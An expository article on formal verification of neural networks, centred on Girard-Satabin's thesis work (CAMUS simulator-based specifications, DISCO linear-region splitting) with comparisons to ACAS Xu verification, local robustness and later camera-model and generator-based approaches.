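# Zakaria Chihani and Julien Girard-Satabin on specifying and verifying perception networks

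## Why it is hard to prove anything about a network that reads images

Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to prove that a computer program does what its designers require. Aircraft makers rely on it for flight software. It works poorly on neural networks, and worst on perception networks, which take raw sensor data such as a camera image and output what they detect or a decision based on it.

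Julien Girard-Satabin defended a doctoral thesis on this problem, *Verification and validation of Machine Learning techniques*, at Université Paris-Saclay on 9 November 2021. Marc Schoenauer directed it, and Zakaria Chihani and Guillaume Charpiat co-supervised it. Girard-Satabin and Chihani worked at CEA List, a research institute of the French atomic energy commission. Schoenauer and Charpiat belonged to TAU, a machine-learning team at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. All four wrote the two main papers behind the thesis together, one of them with Aymeric Varasse of CEA List. A grant from the French Ministry of Defence paid for part of the doctorate.

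### What counts as a proof

To test a program is to run it on some inputs and look at what comes out. A proof has to cover the inputs nobody tried as well. It needs a condition P that says which inputs matter, a condition Q that says which outputs are acceptable, and a check of everything P allows. For a network f the claim to prove is:

for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

P and Q together are the specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, written so that a computer can check it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), which Girard-Satabin co-wrote, still sets out the problem in this form.

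Since x usually ranges over infinitely many values, a computer cannot check them one at a time. Verification tools instead search for a single x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. Any such x is a counterexample, an input on which the network fails. If the tool establishes that no such x exists, it returns UNSAT ("unsatisfiable"), which proves that f(x) satisfies Q whenever x satisfies P.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this goes. It comes from slides that Girard (2018), in *Reading group*, prepared early in the project, before the double surname. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons a and b, and one output y. Each hidden neuron applies the function max(x, 0), known as ReLU, to its weighted sum of inputs. With the weights Girard chose:

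a = max(x, 0), b = max(−x, 0), y = a + b.

The claim is that the network returns every non-negative input unchanged, so y = x whenever x ≥ 0. To prove it, the solver takes the three equations, the condition x ≥ 0 and the opposite of the claim, y ≠ x. When x ≥ 0, a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which contradicts y ≠ x. The solver therefore returns UNSAT, and the claim holds. Without the condition x ≥ 0, the solver would find a violation such as x = −1, which gives y = 1.

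The negation is easy to forget. The file on Girard's slide asserts y = x rather than its negation, so the values the solver finds show only that the network copies at least one input correctly.

A verification tool is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe, and complete if it finds a violation whenever one exists. Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) aimed for both in *DISCO Verification*. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021), who both sat on the thesis jury, treat soundness as a requirement for any formal method. They also point out that complete methods are typically sound for exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so the proof applies to a slightly idealised network.

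### Two cases for every neuron

A ReLU neuron is active when its weighted sum is positive, and it then passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero. Its behaviour is linear in either state, so if every neuron's state were fixed, the whole network would be one linear function, which is easy to analyse. But nobody knows the states in advance, and a network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

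Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among the problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Practical tools try to skip most of the combinations, and they do so in several ways:

- An SMT solver decides whether any values of the variables can make a logical and arithmetical formula true. It can split a ReLU into its two cases and backtrack when one of them leads to a contradiction.
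- Linear programming finds the best values of variables subject to linear inequalities. It is fast, but it cannot express a ReLU that might be in either state.
- Mixed-integer programming adds variables that may only take whole values. One such variable per neuron, equal to 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is active.
- Over-approximation gives up on computing the exact outputs. It computes a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain them.

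Girard's toy network also shows how the last approach loses precision. If x ranges from −1 to 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so an analysis that tracks only these ranges concludes that y lies between 0 and 2. But y never exceeds 1, because a and b are never both positive. The analysis would therefore raise a false alarm when used to prove that y ≤ 1. It is sound, because the larger range includes every real output, but it is not complete. Incomplete methods are faster, however. Urban and Miné reported in 2021 that complete methods generally needed several hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, while incomplete ones needed at most a few minutes for networks with thousands.

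### Distances and angles against pedestrians

All of this assumes that P and Q are given. That is reasonable for ACAS Xu, a well-known collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small neural networks, which fit in under three megabytes, as a possible replacement. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

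With inputs like these an engineer can write a safety rule down directly. One of the ten rules that Katz and colleagues checked says that if the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As a condition P this becomes:

- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- an angle to the intruder within 0.06 radians of dead ahead
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, so that the two aircraft face each other almost exactly
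- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 960 for the intruder.

Q is the condition that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. The Reluplex solver took just under eight hours of computing in total to return UNSAT for all 42 networks to which the rule applied.

Another rule said that "clear of conflict" should never be the *worst*-rated advice when the intruder is far away and much slower, but Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the rule. Another search found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, a real defect that the team planned to fix by retraining. In both cases people could examine the counterexample and argue about it, because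 they understood what its distances and angles meant.

Solvers have since become much faster on these networks. Urban and Miné report that by 2021 the NNENUM tool could verify the whole ACAS Xu benchmark in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. The networks are still used as tests, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists ACAS Xu queries that several competing tools settle. Verification basically works for networks of this kind, which have only a handful of meaningful inputs.

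When the input is a photograph instead of five numbers, the rule for a self-driving car is just as easy to state: it must detect every pedestrian in the image, whatever the weather or camera angle. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues tried to put this requirement in the same logical form but got stuck on P, which must pick out the images x that contain a pedestrian. Any grid of pixel values is an image, and almost all such grids are noise. Nobody has an exact description of what a pedestrian looks like, let alone one that allows for fog, darkness and every viewing angle.

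Q is also hard to specify. To say that the network found all the pedestrians, the specification has to state how many there are and where they stand, but the pixels aren't labelled with that information. A program that could extract it from any image without error would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, so verifying the network would be unnecessary. In the paper, the resulting formula has question marks in place of the set of inputs and the property.

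ACAS Xu does not have this problem because its network receives the intruder's position from sensors and communications with the ground, so it does not have to perceive anything. A faster solver would not help with the photograph, because there is no formula for the solver to check.

Carmakers rely on road tests and simulation instead of proof, but tests give at best a statistical bound on failures. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a fatal crash after which the manufacturer admitted that the camera had failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination few test designers would have thought of.

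### Why researchers settled for local robustness

Most researchers who wanted to prove something about image networks chose local robustness, a property that avoids the question of what an image contains. It means that small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. For an image, each pixel value can change by at most δ.

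Local robustness is appealing because P is now a small box around one known image and Q is a comparison between output scores, so existing solvers can handle both as they are. It also addressed a pressing problem. Researchers had found adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an accurate network give a wrong answer. A proof of local robustness rules out such images within the box.

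It also gives a range for the safe distance around an input. Katz and colleagues tried five inputs and five values of δ on one of the ACAS Xu networks. At the first input they found violations for δ = 0.05 and above, and proved that there were none at 0.025, so the safe distance lies between the two. Other inputs gave different distances, so a result for one input can't be assumed to hold for another.

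The weakness of a robustness proof is that it compares the network's answers near x with the network's own answer at x, without checking whether that answer is right. Suppose the network labels a photograph of a pedestrian as an empty road. If it is robust there, it will also label every nearby version of the photograph as an empty road. For this reason, Cordeiro and colleagues class robustness as a "geometric" property, one that doesn't depend on what the data mean.

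The box is also tiny compared with the changes that matter on a road. A pedestrian who takes one step to the left changes many pixels by much more than any δ in use.

The CAMUS paper defines a global version of robustness, in which any two inputs within a distance ε of each other must receive the same label, and calls its verification intractable. The property is also undesirable over the full space of possible images. Any image can be changed into any other in steps smaller than ε, so a network that satisfied the property would have to give every image the same label.

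In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues wrote that in most cases there was still no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples, which amounts to checking local robustness around each one.

### Three obstacles and three answers

Girard's 2018 slides gave a rather loose list of reasons why existing methods do not carry over, including the number of parameters (25 million in one common image network), the unknown environment of a vision system, and the counterintuitive geometry of high-dimensional spaces. By 2021 the thesis had narrowed the causes to three, each of which is addressed by a piece of work.

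It is hard to prove that a network detects pedestrians because there is no formal specification of which pixel inputs contain one. CAMUS addresses this by including the simulator that generates the images, so that a specification can refer to the objects placed in the scene instead of the pixels.

Every ReLU neuron has two states, which causes a combinatorial explosion. DISCO addresses this by dividing the inputs into regions on which the network is linear and verifying them separately, in parallel.

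The lack of a common representation is a more practical obstacle. Machine-learning software and solvers come from different research communities and use different file formats, so somebody has to translate a trained network into a formula before any proof can begin. The prototype platform ISAIEH appears to address this obstacle, since it reads networks in a shared format and writes them out for several kinds of solver. The thesis abstract does not make this connection outright, but presents ISAIEH as the platform where CAMUS and DISCO are implemented. CEA List later took up the same task with a larger platform, CAISAR.

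Translation is an engineering problem, and better algorithms can reduce the explosion of cases even if they never eliminate it. The missing specification is the most fundamental of the three obstacles, because without one even an infinitely fast solver has nothing to prove. The thesis's claim to reach perception networks therefore depends mostly on CAMUS. CAMUS also makes the solver's task harder, since the formula has to describe a simulator as well as a network.

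## CAMUS: using a simulator to say what an image contains

Unlike a photograph, a simulated image comes with a description of its contents. Before a driving simulator can draw a street, somebody has to enter where the pedestrians stand, how the road runs and what the weather is like. Carmakers already train and test networks on such images, partly because collecting data on real roads is slow and expensive. CAMUS, short for "Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators", makes the simulator part of the statement that the solver must prove.

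### A property of scenes

Girard-Satabin and colleagues treat the simulator as a function g that takes a configuration s and outputs an image g(s). The configuration contains everything the simulator needs to draw one scene, which may be thousands or even millions of values for a realistic simulator. S is the set of all allowed configurations.

The perception network p reads the image and returns p(g(s)). The property to prove is:

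for every s in S, Φ(s, p(g(s))) holds.

Φ is the safety requirement, and it can refer to s as well as the network's output. This fills both gaps in the pedestrian formula. "Every image that contains a pedestrian" becomes "every g(s) for which s includes a pedestrian", and the requirement on the output can refer to the pedestrian's position. The simulator's drawing code already defines what a pedestrian looks like, so nobody has to write a separate definition.

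The solver searches for a configuration s that violates Φ. If it returns UNSAT, the network is right about every image the simulator could draw. If it finds a violation, engineers get a scene they can understand, such as a pedestrian at a certain spot in fog. They also don't need to think of the dangerous combinations themselves. For example, S includes a white truck against a bright sky as long as the truck's colour and the sky's brightness are among the parameters.

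The difficulty is that the formula now has to contain g, so the simulator's calculations must be written out as equations for the solver. Running the simulator and looking at the pictures isn't enough. Girard-Satabin and colleagues called this difficulty "a key problem that we plan to address later".

### Separating perception from reasoning

Many driving networks are trained end to end, with an image as input and a driving command as output. CAMUS divides the work between a perception module p, which recovers the scene parameters from the image, and a reasoning module r, which uses them to choose a command. Ideally p undoes exactly what the simulator did:

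for every s in S, p(g(s)) = s.

Engineers can leave out parameters that don't matter for driving, such as image noise or decoration.

Traffic rules do not appear in this equation, so p needs only one proof. A carmaker that starts selling in a country with different rules has to verify a new r, but it can keep p and its proof. Verifying r is also easier than verifying p, because r's inputs are meaningful quantities like those of the ACAS Xu networks.

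Exact equality is a lot to ask of a trained network, so the paper also gives a relaxed form:

for every s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖·‖ measures the distance between two configurations and ε is the largest error allowed. With this relaxation, r must also choose a command that is safe in the true scene s whenever it receives any s′ within ε of s. The paper mentions that r has to handle small errors but doesn't write out this condition, which is needed for the two proofs together to show that the car is safe.

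Hidden objects cause a further problem. Suppose two scenes s₁ and s₂ differ only in where a pedestrian stands behind a truck, so that both produce the same image x. The network gives a single answer p(x), which can be within ε of both scenes only if they are at most 2ε apart. If they are further apart, no network can satisfy the property. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that different scenes do not need to produce different images under the relaxed property, but this is true only if scenes with the same image are nearly identical. A usable specification would have to leave out anything hidden from the camera.

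The paper concedes that the split may make verification more complex and may look like a step backwards, given how well end-to-end training works. It responds that safety engineers accept similar drawbacks in ordinary software. They put a fixed bound on every loop and ban references to functions, which limits what they can write but makes the code safer. This is a good argument for r, which becomes small and checkable. I find no equivalent gain for p, which may have to recover much more information than an end-to-end network needs.

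### The obstacle experiment

The version of the paper presented at the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence includes a small experiment. The images are N × N grids of black and white pixels, and each white pixel is an obstacle. The "simulator" is a Python script that draws an image from the number and positions of the obstacles. The bottom half of the image is a danger zone. If it contains at least one obstacle, the network should answer "change direction", and otherwise "no change".

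The network's two hidden layers have half and a quarter as many neurons as the image has pixels, or roughly 24 and 12 for N = 7. The team trained one network for each image size, turned it into a formula with their translation tool ONNX2SMT, and gave four SMT solvers an hour each to find an obstacle that the network missed.

| Image size | z3 | CVC4 | YICES | COLIBRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | timeout | unknown |
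| 5 × 5 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s | timeout | timeout |
| 7 × 7 | 434 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |

The times show how long the solvers took to return UNSAT, which means that the network never misses an obstacle in the danger zone. Only z3 did so for all three image sizes. It took 14 times as long for 7 × 7 images as for 5 × 5, although they have only about twice as many pixels. The team later used the same task to time DISCO.

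The paper names a second property, that the network never raises a false alarm, but reports no result for it. The omission matters because a network that always output "change direction" would also never miss an obstacle.

### How many images the proof covered

The paper gives the total number of possible images as 512 for N = 3; 2,672 for N = 5; and 19,650 for N = 7. It doesn't explain these totals, so the explanation below is a reconstruction from the numbers.

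For N = 3, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible black-and-white images. The training set had 461 of them and the test set had the other 51, so the team already had every possible image and could have settled the question by running the network on each one.

For N = 7, the total is the number of images with at most three obstacles: 1 + 49 + 1,176 + 18,424 = 19,650. For N = 5, the same count is 1 + 25 + 300 + 2,300 = 2,626, so the printed 2,672 is probably a misprint. A computer can run such a small network on 19,650 images almost instantly, while z3 took seven minutes.

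However, the only constraint the paper describes is that each pixel must be 0 or 1. For N = 7 this allows 2⁴⁹ images, or about 560 trillion. Testing a million of them per second would take almost 18 years. If the team used only this constraint, z3 proved something that testing could not, and the totals in the paper greatly understate it.

The experiment leaves out the two ideas that define CAMUS. The formula contains the constraint on the pixels but not the simulator, and the paper leaves finding a way to encode g and S to future work. The team also did not split the network into perception and reasoning, which they say was unnecessary because an obstacle already has a formal definition here, namely a white pixel. But that also means the task didn't need a simulator to specify what an obstacle is. The experiment shows that a solver can prove something about every input of a tiny image network,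 which is more than local robustness, but it doesn't test whether CAMUS works for images whose contents are hard to define.

### The full-scale test

CEA List's announcement *Trusted AI* (September 2020) described the experiment as a proof of concept on a scaled-down simulator. The next stage was to validate the theory on a full-scale system.

No such validation seems to have followed. The 2021 thesis abstract still calls CAMUS a "theoretical framework". In November 2025 the project page, LRI's *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, still listed only the 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 images, with larger ones "in progress". Girard-Satabin and Chihani had meanwhile moved on to languages and tools for specification. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which they wrote with Alberti, Bobot and other colleagues, says that much of the field's progress still concerns local robustness.

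*System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) combines formal methods with a full-scale simulator, but for testing. It uses CARLA, a driving simulator that the CAMUS paper also mentions. The software generates traffic scenarios from a simplified formal model, runs them in CARLA and checks each run against a formal rule. Because it treats CARLA as a black box, nobody has to turn the simulator into equations, but the results cover only the scenarios it runs.

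### A camera model inside the proof

Yang and Rinard (2019) published the central idea of CAMUS in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, five months before Girard-Satabin and colleagues posted their first version. The CAMUS paper does not cite them and describes the formal verification of perception as "uncharted". Yang and Rinard's "state space" corresponds to S and their "observation process" to g, and they did include g in the proof.

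Their scene is a straight road with a centreline and two side lines. The camera's sideways offset and viewing angle vary, and a network has to estimate both from a 32 × 32 greyscale image. Simple geometry gives the brightness of each pixel: a ray from the pixel through the camera's focal point ends either in the sky or at a particular point on the road. Their algorithm, Tiler, works as follows:

1. It divides the possible offsets and angles into 960,000 small cells.
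2. For each cell, it calculates the darkest and brightest value that each pixel can take while the camera stays within the cell.
3. It uses mixed-integer programming to find the largest and smallest answers the network can give for any image within those pixel ranges.
4. It compares these answers with the true offsets and angles in the cell, which gives an upper bound on the error.

After about 15 hours on 40 processors, Yang and Rinard proved that the offset was never wrong by more than 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres at the scale they suggest, and the angle never by more than 7.13 degrees. In 99% of the state space, the bound on the offset error was below 2.65 units. Tests at sampled positions found errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so the bounds were fairly tight. This guarantee is basically the relaxed CAMUS property, except that the algorithm calculates ε instead of having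 it chosen in advance.

Their definition also covers images that several camera positions could produce. The error is then the distance from the network's answer to the farthest of those positions, so an ambiguous scene has a large error bound.

The method suits scenes with few parameters, because each new parameter multiplies the number of cells. Adding a third parameter with 1,000 steps would turn 960,000 cells into 960 million, and a street scene with several pedestrians has far more than three parameters.

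Later work used richer camera models. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that builds the scene from triangles and groups all camera positions that give exactly the same image. The largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses geometric transformations to calculate sound bounds on the images that a given range of states can produce.

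### Learned image generators

Real streets are too complicated for such geometry. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there is no established method for modelling the range of real images mathematically, and that one current substitute is a neural network that generates images.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues applied this idea to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. They trained a generator to turn the aircraft's position, plus a few numbers for other sources of variation, into a plausible camera image. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gave them a single neural network with a handful of inputs, which existing tools can verify. This avoids the problem CAMUS left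 open, because g is now a network too and needs no separate encoding.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports the most recent results. In its main benchmark, a car has to stop before it reaches an obstacle, and the starting distances and speeds are divided into a grid of 10,000 cells. With a generator for greyscale images, an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 in 1,043 GPU-hours and found that 6,536 are safe and 3,464 contain at least one unsafe start. Most of the unsafe cells contain starts from which no network could stop the car in time. The benchmark's braking constants imply that a car at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop, and that about 32% of all starting states end in a collision even with full braking from the first moment.

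For colour images, they trained a new generator whose extra inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The extra inputs of earlier generators had no clear physical meaning. Verification decided over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, though with a simpler perception network than the benchmark's original. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a generator that has no extra inputs and draws exactly one image for each state. This makes verification easier, but the proof no longer covers changes in lighting or weather.

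The images in the braking benchmark come from CARLA, a full-scale simulator, but the formal proof uses a small generator network that imitates CARLA. The colour generator has about 29,000 parameters and draws 32 × 32 images. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, its images score 0.82 against new CARLA frames. The greyscale generator, the one with the complete proof, scores only 0.45. CARLA itself simulates a camera, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the real camera it replaces.

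CAMUS has the same weakness. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require simulated images to be realistic and varied enough, but they offer no way to measure either property. If the simulator never produces glare on a wet road, a proof about its images doesn't cover that case. Sydney Katz and colleagues at least measured how closely their generator could match each training image, which shows how well it covers the images already collected.

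### Specifications learned from real images

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) did without a simulator in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied an Audi network that takes camera images and calculates the next point a car should drive to. People labelled real images according to a property such as "the road bends to the right". The researchers then trained a small second network, the characterizer, to recognise this property from the values of neurons near the Audi network's output. A solver then looks for neuron values that the characterizer classifies as a right-hand bend but that lead to an undesired driving suggestion. The solver has to analyse only the last few layers, so the method can handle very large networks.

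They proved that when the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight on. The proof covers only neuron values within the range seen in the training data, so the car must check while driving that the values stay within that range. The characterizer did hardly better than chance on traffic in neighbouring lanes, probably because the Audi network had already discarded that information.

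The characterizer is also a perception network, and nobody has proved it correct. Cheng and colleagues first assume that it makes no mistakes. Without that assumption, their guarantee becomes statistical. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it, the claim holds with probability 1 − γ. CAMUS avoids this circularity because the contents of a simulated image are already known, but it works only on simulated images, not real ones.

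Perception contracts, which Mitra and colleagues also survey, divide the problem much as CAMUS does, but only one part is proved. A contract limits how far the network's estimate may be from the truth, and unlike a single ε, this limit can vary by situation. Researchers prove that the rest of the system is safe if the contract holds, then check the contract itself against labelled data. One team used this approach to find the lighting conditions and sun angles in which an automated landing system is safe. Because labelled data is expensive to collect in the real world but easy to get from a simulator, these contracts also often depend on simulated images.

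## DISCO: splitting a network's inputs into regions where it is linear

Once a specification is written, a solver still has to prove that the network meets it. In the obstacle experiment, three of the four solvers failed on 7 × 7 images, although the network had only about 36 ReLU neurons. DISCO, short for "Division of Input Space into COnvex polytopes", replaces one hard problem containing ReLUs with many easy problems without them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2021, and Girard-Satabin presented a paper on the same idea at a French programming conference that April.

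### Why the regions are polytopes

When every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a single linear function. The inputs that produce a given combination of states form a linear region, which the DISCO paper calls a facet.

These regions have flat sides. A first-layer neuron switches on where its weighted sum of the inputs crosses zero. This boundary is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. Within a region where the states of the first-layer neurons are fixed, their outputs are linear in the original inputs, so a second-layer neuron, which receives those outputs, also has a flat boundary there. The same argument applies to every later layer. A linear region is therefore the set of inputs on a particular side of one flat boundary per neuron. If the inputs have upper and lower limits, this set is a convex polytope, which generalizes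 the convex polygon to any number of dimensions.

A linear function on a convex polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. As Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur point out in *SyReNN*, checking the corners is therefore enough to prove that all outputs lie in an acceptable convex set. Linear programming finds the maximum without listing every corner.

### Finding the regions

Most combinations of neuron states never occur, so DISCO has to find those that do. It goes through the network neuron by neuron and keeps a list of constraints on the input:

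1. The list starts with the limits on the inputs.
2. For the next neuron, a solver checks whether any input on the current list makes the neuron active, and whether any makes it inactive.
3. If only one state is possible, DISCO adds the constraint for that state and moves on.
4. If both are possible, it copies the list, adds the "active" constraint to one copy and the "inactive" constraint to the other, and continues with both in parallel.
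5. When no neurons are left, each list describes one linear region.

DISCO then gives a solver each region and the linear function the network computes there. The solver searches the region for an input that violates the property. These checks are independent, so they can also run in parallel. The method is sound and complete because every allowed input belongs to some region, so the property holds for the network exactly when it holds in all the regions.

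Dropping an impossible state early also removes every combination that would have followed from it. Each list describes a part of the input space that contains at least one real region, so finding all R regions of a network with n neurons takes at most 2nR solver calls. The number of calls therefore depends on how many regions exist rather than on the 2ⁿ possible combinations.

### A network with six regions

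Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and three neurons:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

Its output is y = y₁ + y₂ − y₃, and the claim is that y never exceeds 1. Considering each neuron's range separately doesn't prove this, because y₁ and y₂ can each reach 1 and y₃ can be 0, which gives an upper bound of 2.

DISCO starts with y₁. Both states are possible, so it makes two lists, then splits each list on y₂, which gives four. y₃ can be active only if x₁ + x₂ is more than 1.5. That is impossible in the two lists where y₁ is inactive, because the sum there is at most 1. DISCO keeps those two as they are and splits the other two, so six of the eight combinations remain.

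| Active neurons | Region within the square | Output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| y₁ | 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0.5 |
| y₁, y₂ | 1 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| y₁, y₃ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 | 1 |

Neighbouring regions here share their boundaries, which is harmless because their linear functions agree there. None of the six maxima is above 1, so the claim is true.

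### Faster on obstacles, slower on multiplication

Girard-Satabin and colleagues built DISCO inside their translation tool ISAIEH and tested it on a laptop with two kinds of network. One did the obstacle-detection task from the CAMUS paper. The other learned to multiply N numbers between 0.5 and 2, and came in three sizes, "simple", "big" and "super". They used the SMT solver z3 for the obstacle problems and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, for the multiplication problems. As a baseline, they ran the same kind of solver on the whole network at once.

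| Problem | Without splitting | Finding regions | Checking regions | DISCO in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 5 × 5 | 132 s | 0.86 s | 23.7 s | 24.56 s |
| Obstacles, 7 × 7 | over 10,000 s | 15.4 s | 1,393 s | about 1,400 s |
| Multiplication, 4 inputs, super | 5.43 s | 13.1 s | 0.71 s | 13.8 s |
| Multiplication, 5 inputs, super | 0.10 s | 381 s | 16.2 s | 398 s |
| Multiplication, 7 inputs, simple | 0.047 s | 227 s | 16.8 s | 244 s |

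On the obstacle task, DISCO was over five times faster than the baseline for 5 × 5 images and at least seven times faster for 7 × 7 images, where the baseline hit its time limit. On multiplication, DISCO's total time was longer than the baseline's for all 25 networks listed, and about 5,000 times as long for the seven-input network in the table.

The paper is partly defensible because the regions depend on the network and not on the property, so one search can be reused for any number of proofs. For the four-input "super" network, checking the regions takes 4.7 seconds less per property than the baseline, so the time saved would exceed the 13.1-second search after three properties. Reuse helps only if checking the regions is faster than the baseline, which was true for just seven of the 25 networks, none with more than four inputs.

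Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest that the multiplication networks have far fewer regions than the obstacle networks, so finding them and running the checks in parallel isn't worth the overhead. The times in the table don't fit this explanation well, since the search took 227 seconds for a multiplication network with about 24 neurons and 15 seconds for the larger 7 × 7 obstacle network. It is hard to be sure, because the paper gives no region count for the obstacle networks and the linear-programming version was separate software.

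They also point out that the baseline stops at the first violation, while their version of DISCO waits for every region to finish. This could matter a lot if many of the multiplication networks failed the test, but the paper doesn't report which ones passed.

The test itself is a strange one. A product isn't a linear function, so linear programming can't express the requirement that the output equal the product. The solver checks a linear lower bound instead. For two inputs the bound is

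x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ≤ x₁x₂,

which is true for all numbers between 0.5 and 2. A network passes if its output is never below the left-hand side. It could answer 2.5 for 2 × 2, or 100 for everything, and still pass. On the other hand, the bound equals the true product at 0.5 × 2, so a network that answered 0.99 there would fail. A pass therefore says little about whether the network can multiply, though the problems still serve for comparing run times.

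### The 434-second figure

The 7 × 7 obstacle result also has a problem. In the CAMUS paper a year earlier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues reported that z3 took 434 seconds on a 7 × 7 task of the same kind, without splitting. That is less than a third of DISCO's time and at least 23 times faster than the baseline in the DISCO paper.

The two figures may not be comparable. The CAMUS formula used z3's theory of non-linear arithmetic and the DISCO formula its theory of linear arithmetic, which z3 handles with different algorithms. The CAMUS formula restricted every pixel to 0 or 1, while DISCO starts from a box of allowed inputs, and the DISCO paper doesn't specify whether pixels could take values in between. The CAMUS times cover only missed obstacles, whereas the DISCO paper lists false alarms as a second property to check. The networks may also have differed, and the CAMUS paper doesn't give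 the computer or the version of z3.

The speed-up holds against the baseline in the same paper, but that baseline may have been unusually slow. Running both formulas on the same network and machine would settle whether it was, but neither paper does this.

### How many regions there are

The hope behind DISCO was that trained networks have far fewer regions than 2ⁿ. Some of the reduction is plain geometry. If a single layer has n neurons and d inputs, its n flat boundaries can divide the input space into at most

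C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and five inputs, so it can create at most about 2.4 million regions, while 2⁵⁰ is about a million billion.

This guarantee fails when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, because the sum is then exactly 2ⁿ. The first layer of the 7 × 7 obstacle network has 24 neurons and 49 inputs, so geometry alone allows all 16.8 million combinations. The limits on the pixels must have ruled out most of them, because the search finished in 15 seconds.

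For deeper networks, Girard-Satabin and colleagues rely on two 2019 papers by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, who derived a bound that grows polynomially with the number of neurons instead of exponentially. Most of the multiplication networks had ten to a hundred times fewer regions than this bound, but the number of regions still seemed to grow exponentially as the networks got larger. This doesn't contradict Hanin and Rolnick, because their bound is polynomial for a fixed number of inputs, while the experiments increased the inputs and the neurons together.

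SyReNN avoids the problem by looking only at two-dimensional slices of the input space. Sotoudeh and colleagues compute the exact regions within a slice. The worst case is still exponential, but they did not encounter it in practice. Their plot of an ACAS Xu network showed an area behind the aircraft where the network may advise a weak left turn when an intruder is on the left, turning the aircraft towards it. Such a plot is useful to an engineer, but it proves nothing about inputs outside the slice.

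### Training a network to have fewer regions

Another option is to change the network. Maximum-margin regularization, which Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein proposed in 2019 to make networks more robust, adds a penalty during training for every example that lies close to a region boundary:

penalty = max(0, 1 − d/γ).

Here d is the distance from the example to the nearest boundary and γ is the distance the designers want. The penalty is zero once d reaches γ. Training pushes the boundaries away from the examples, and some boundaries leave the input space altogether.

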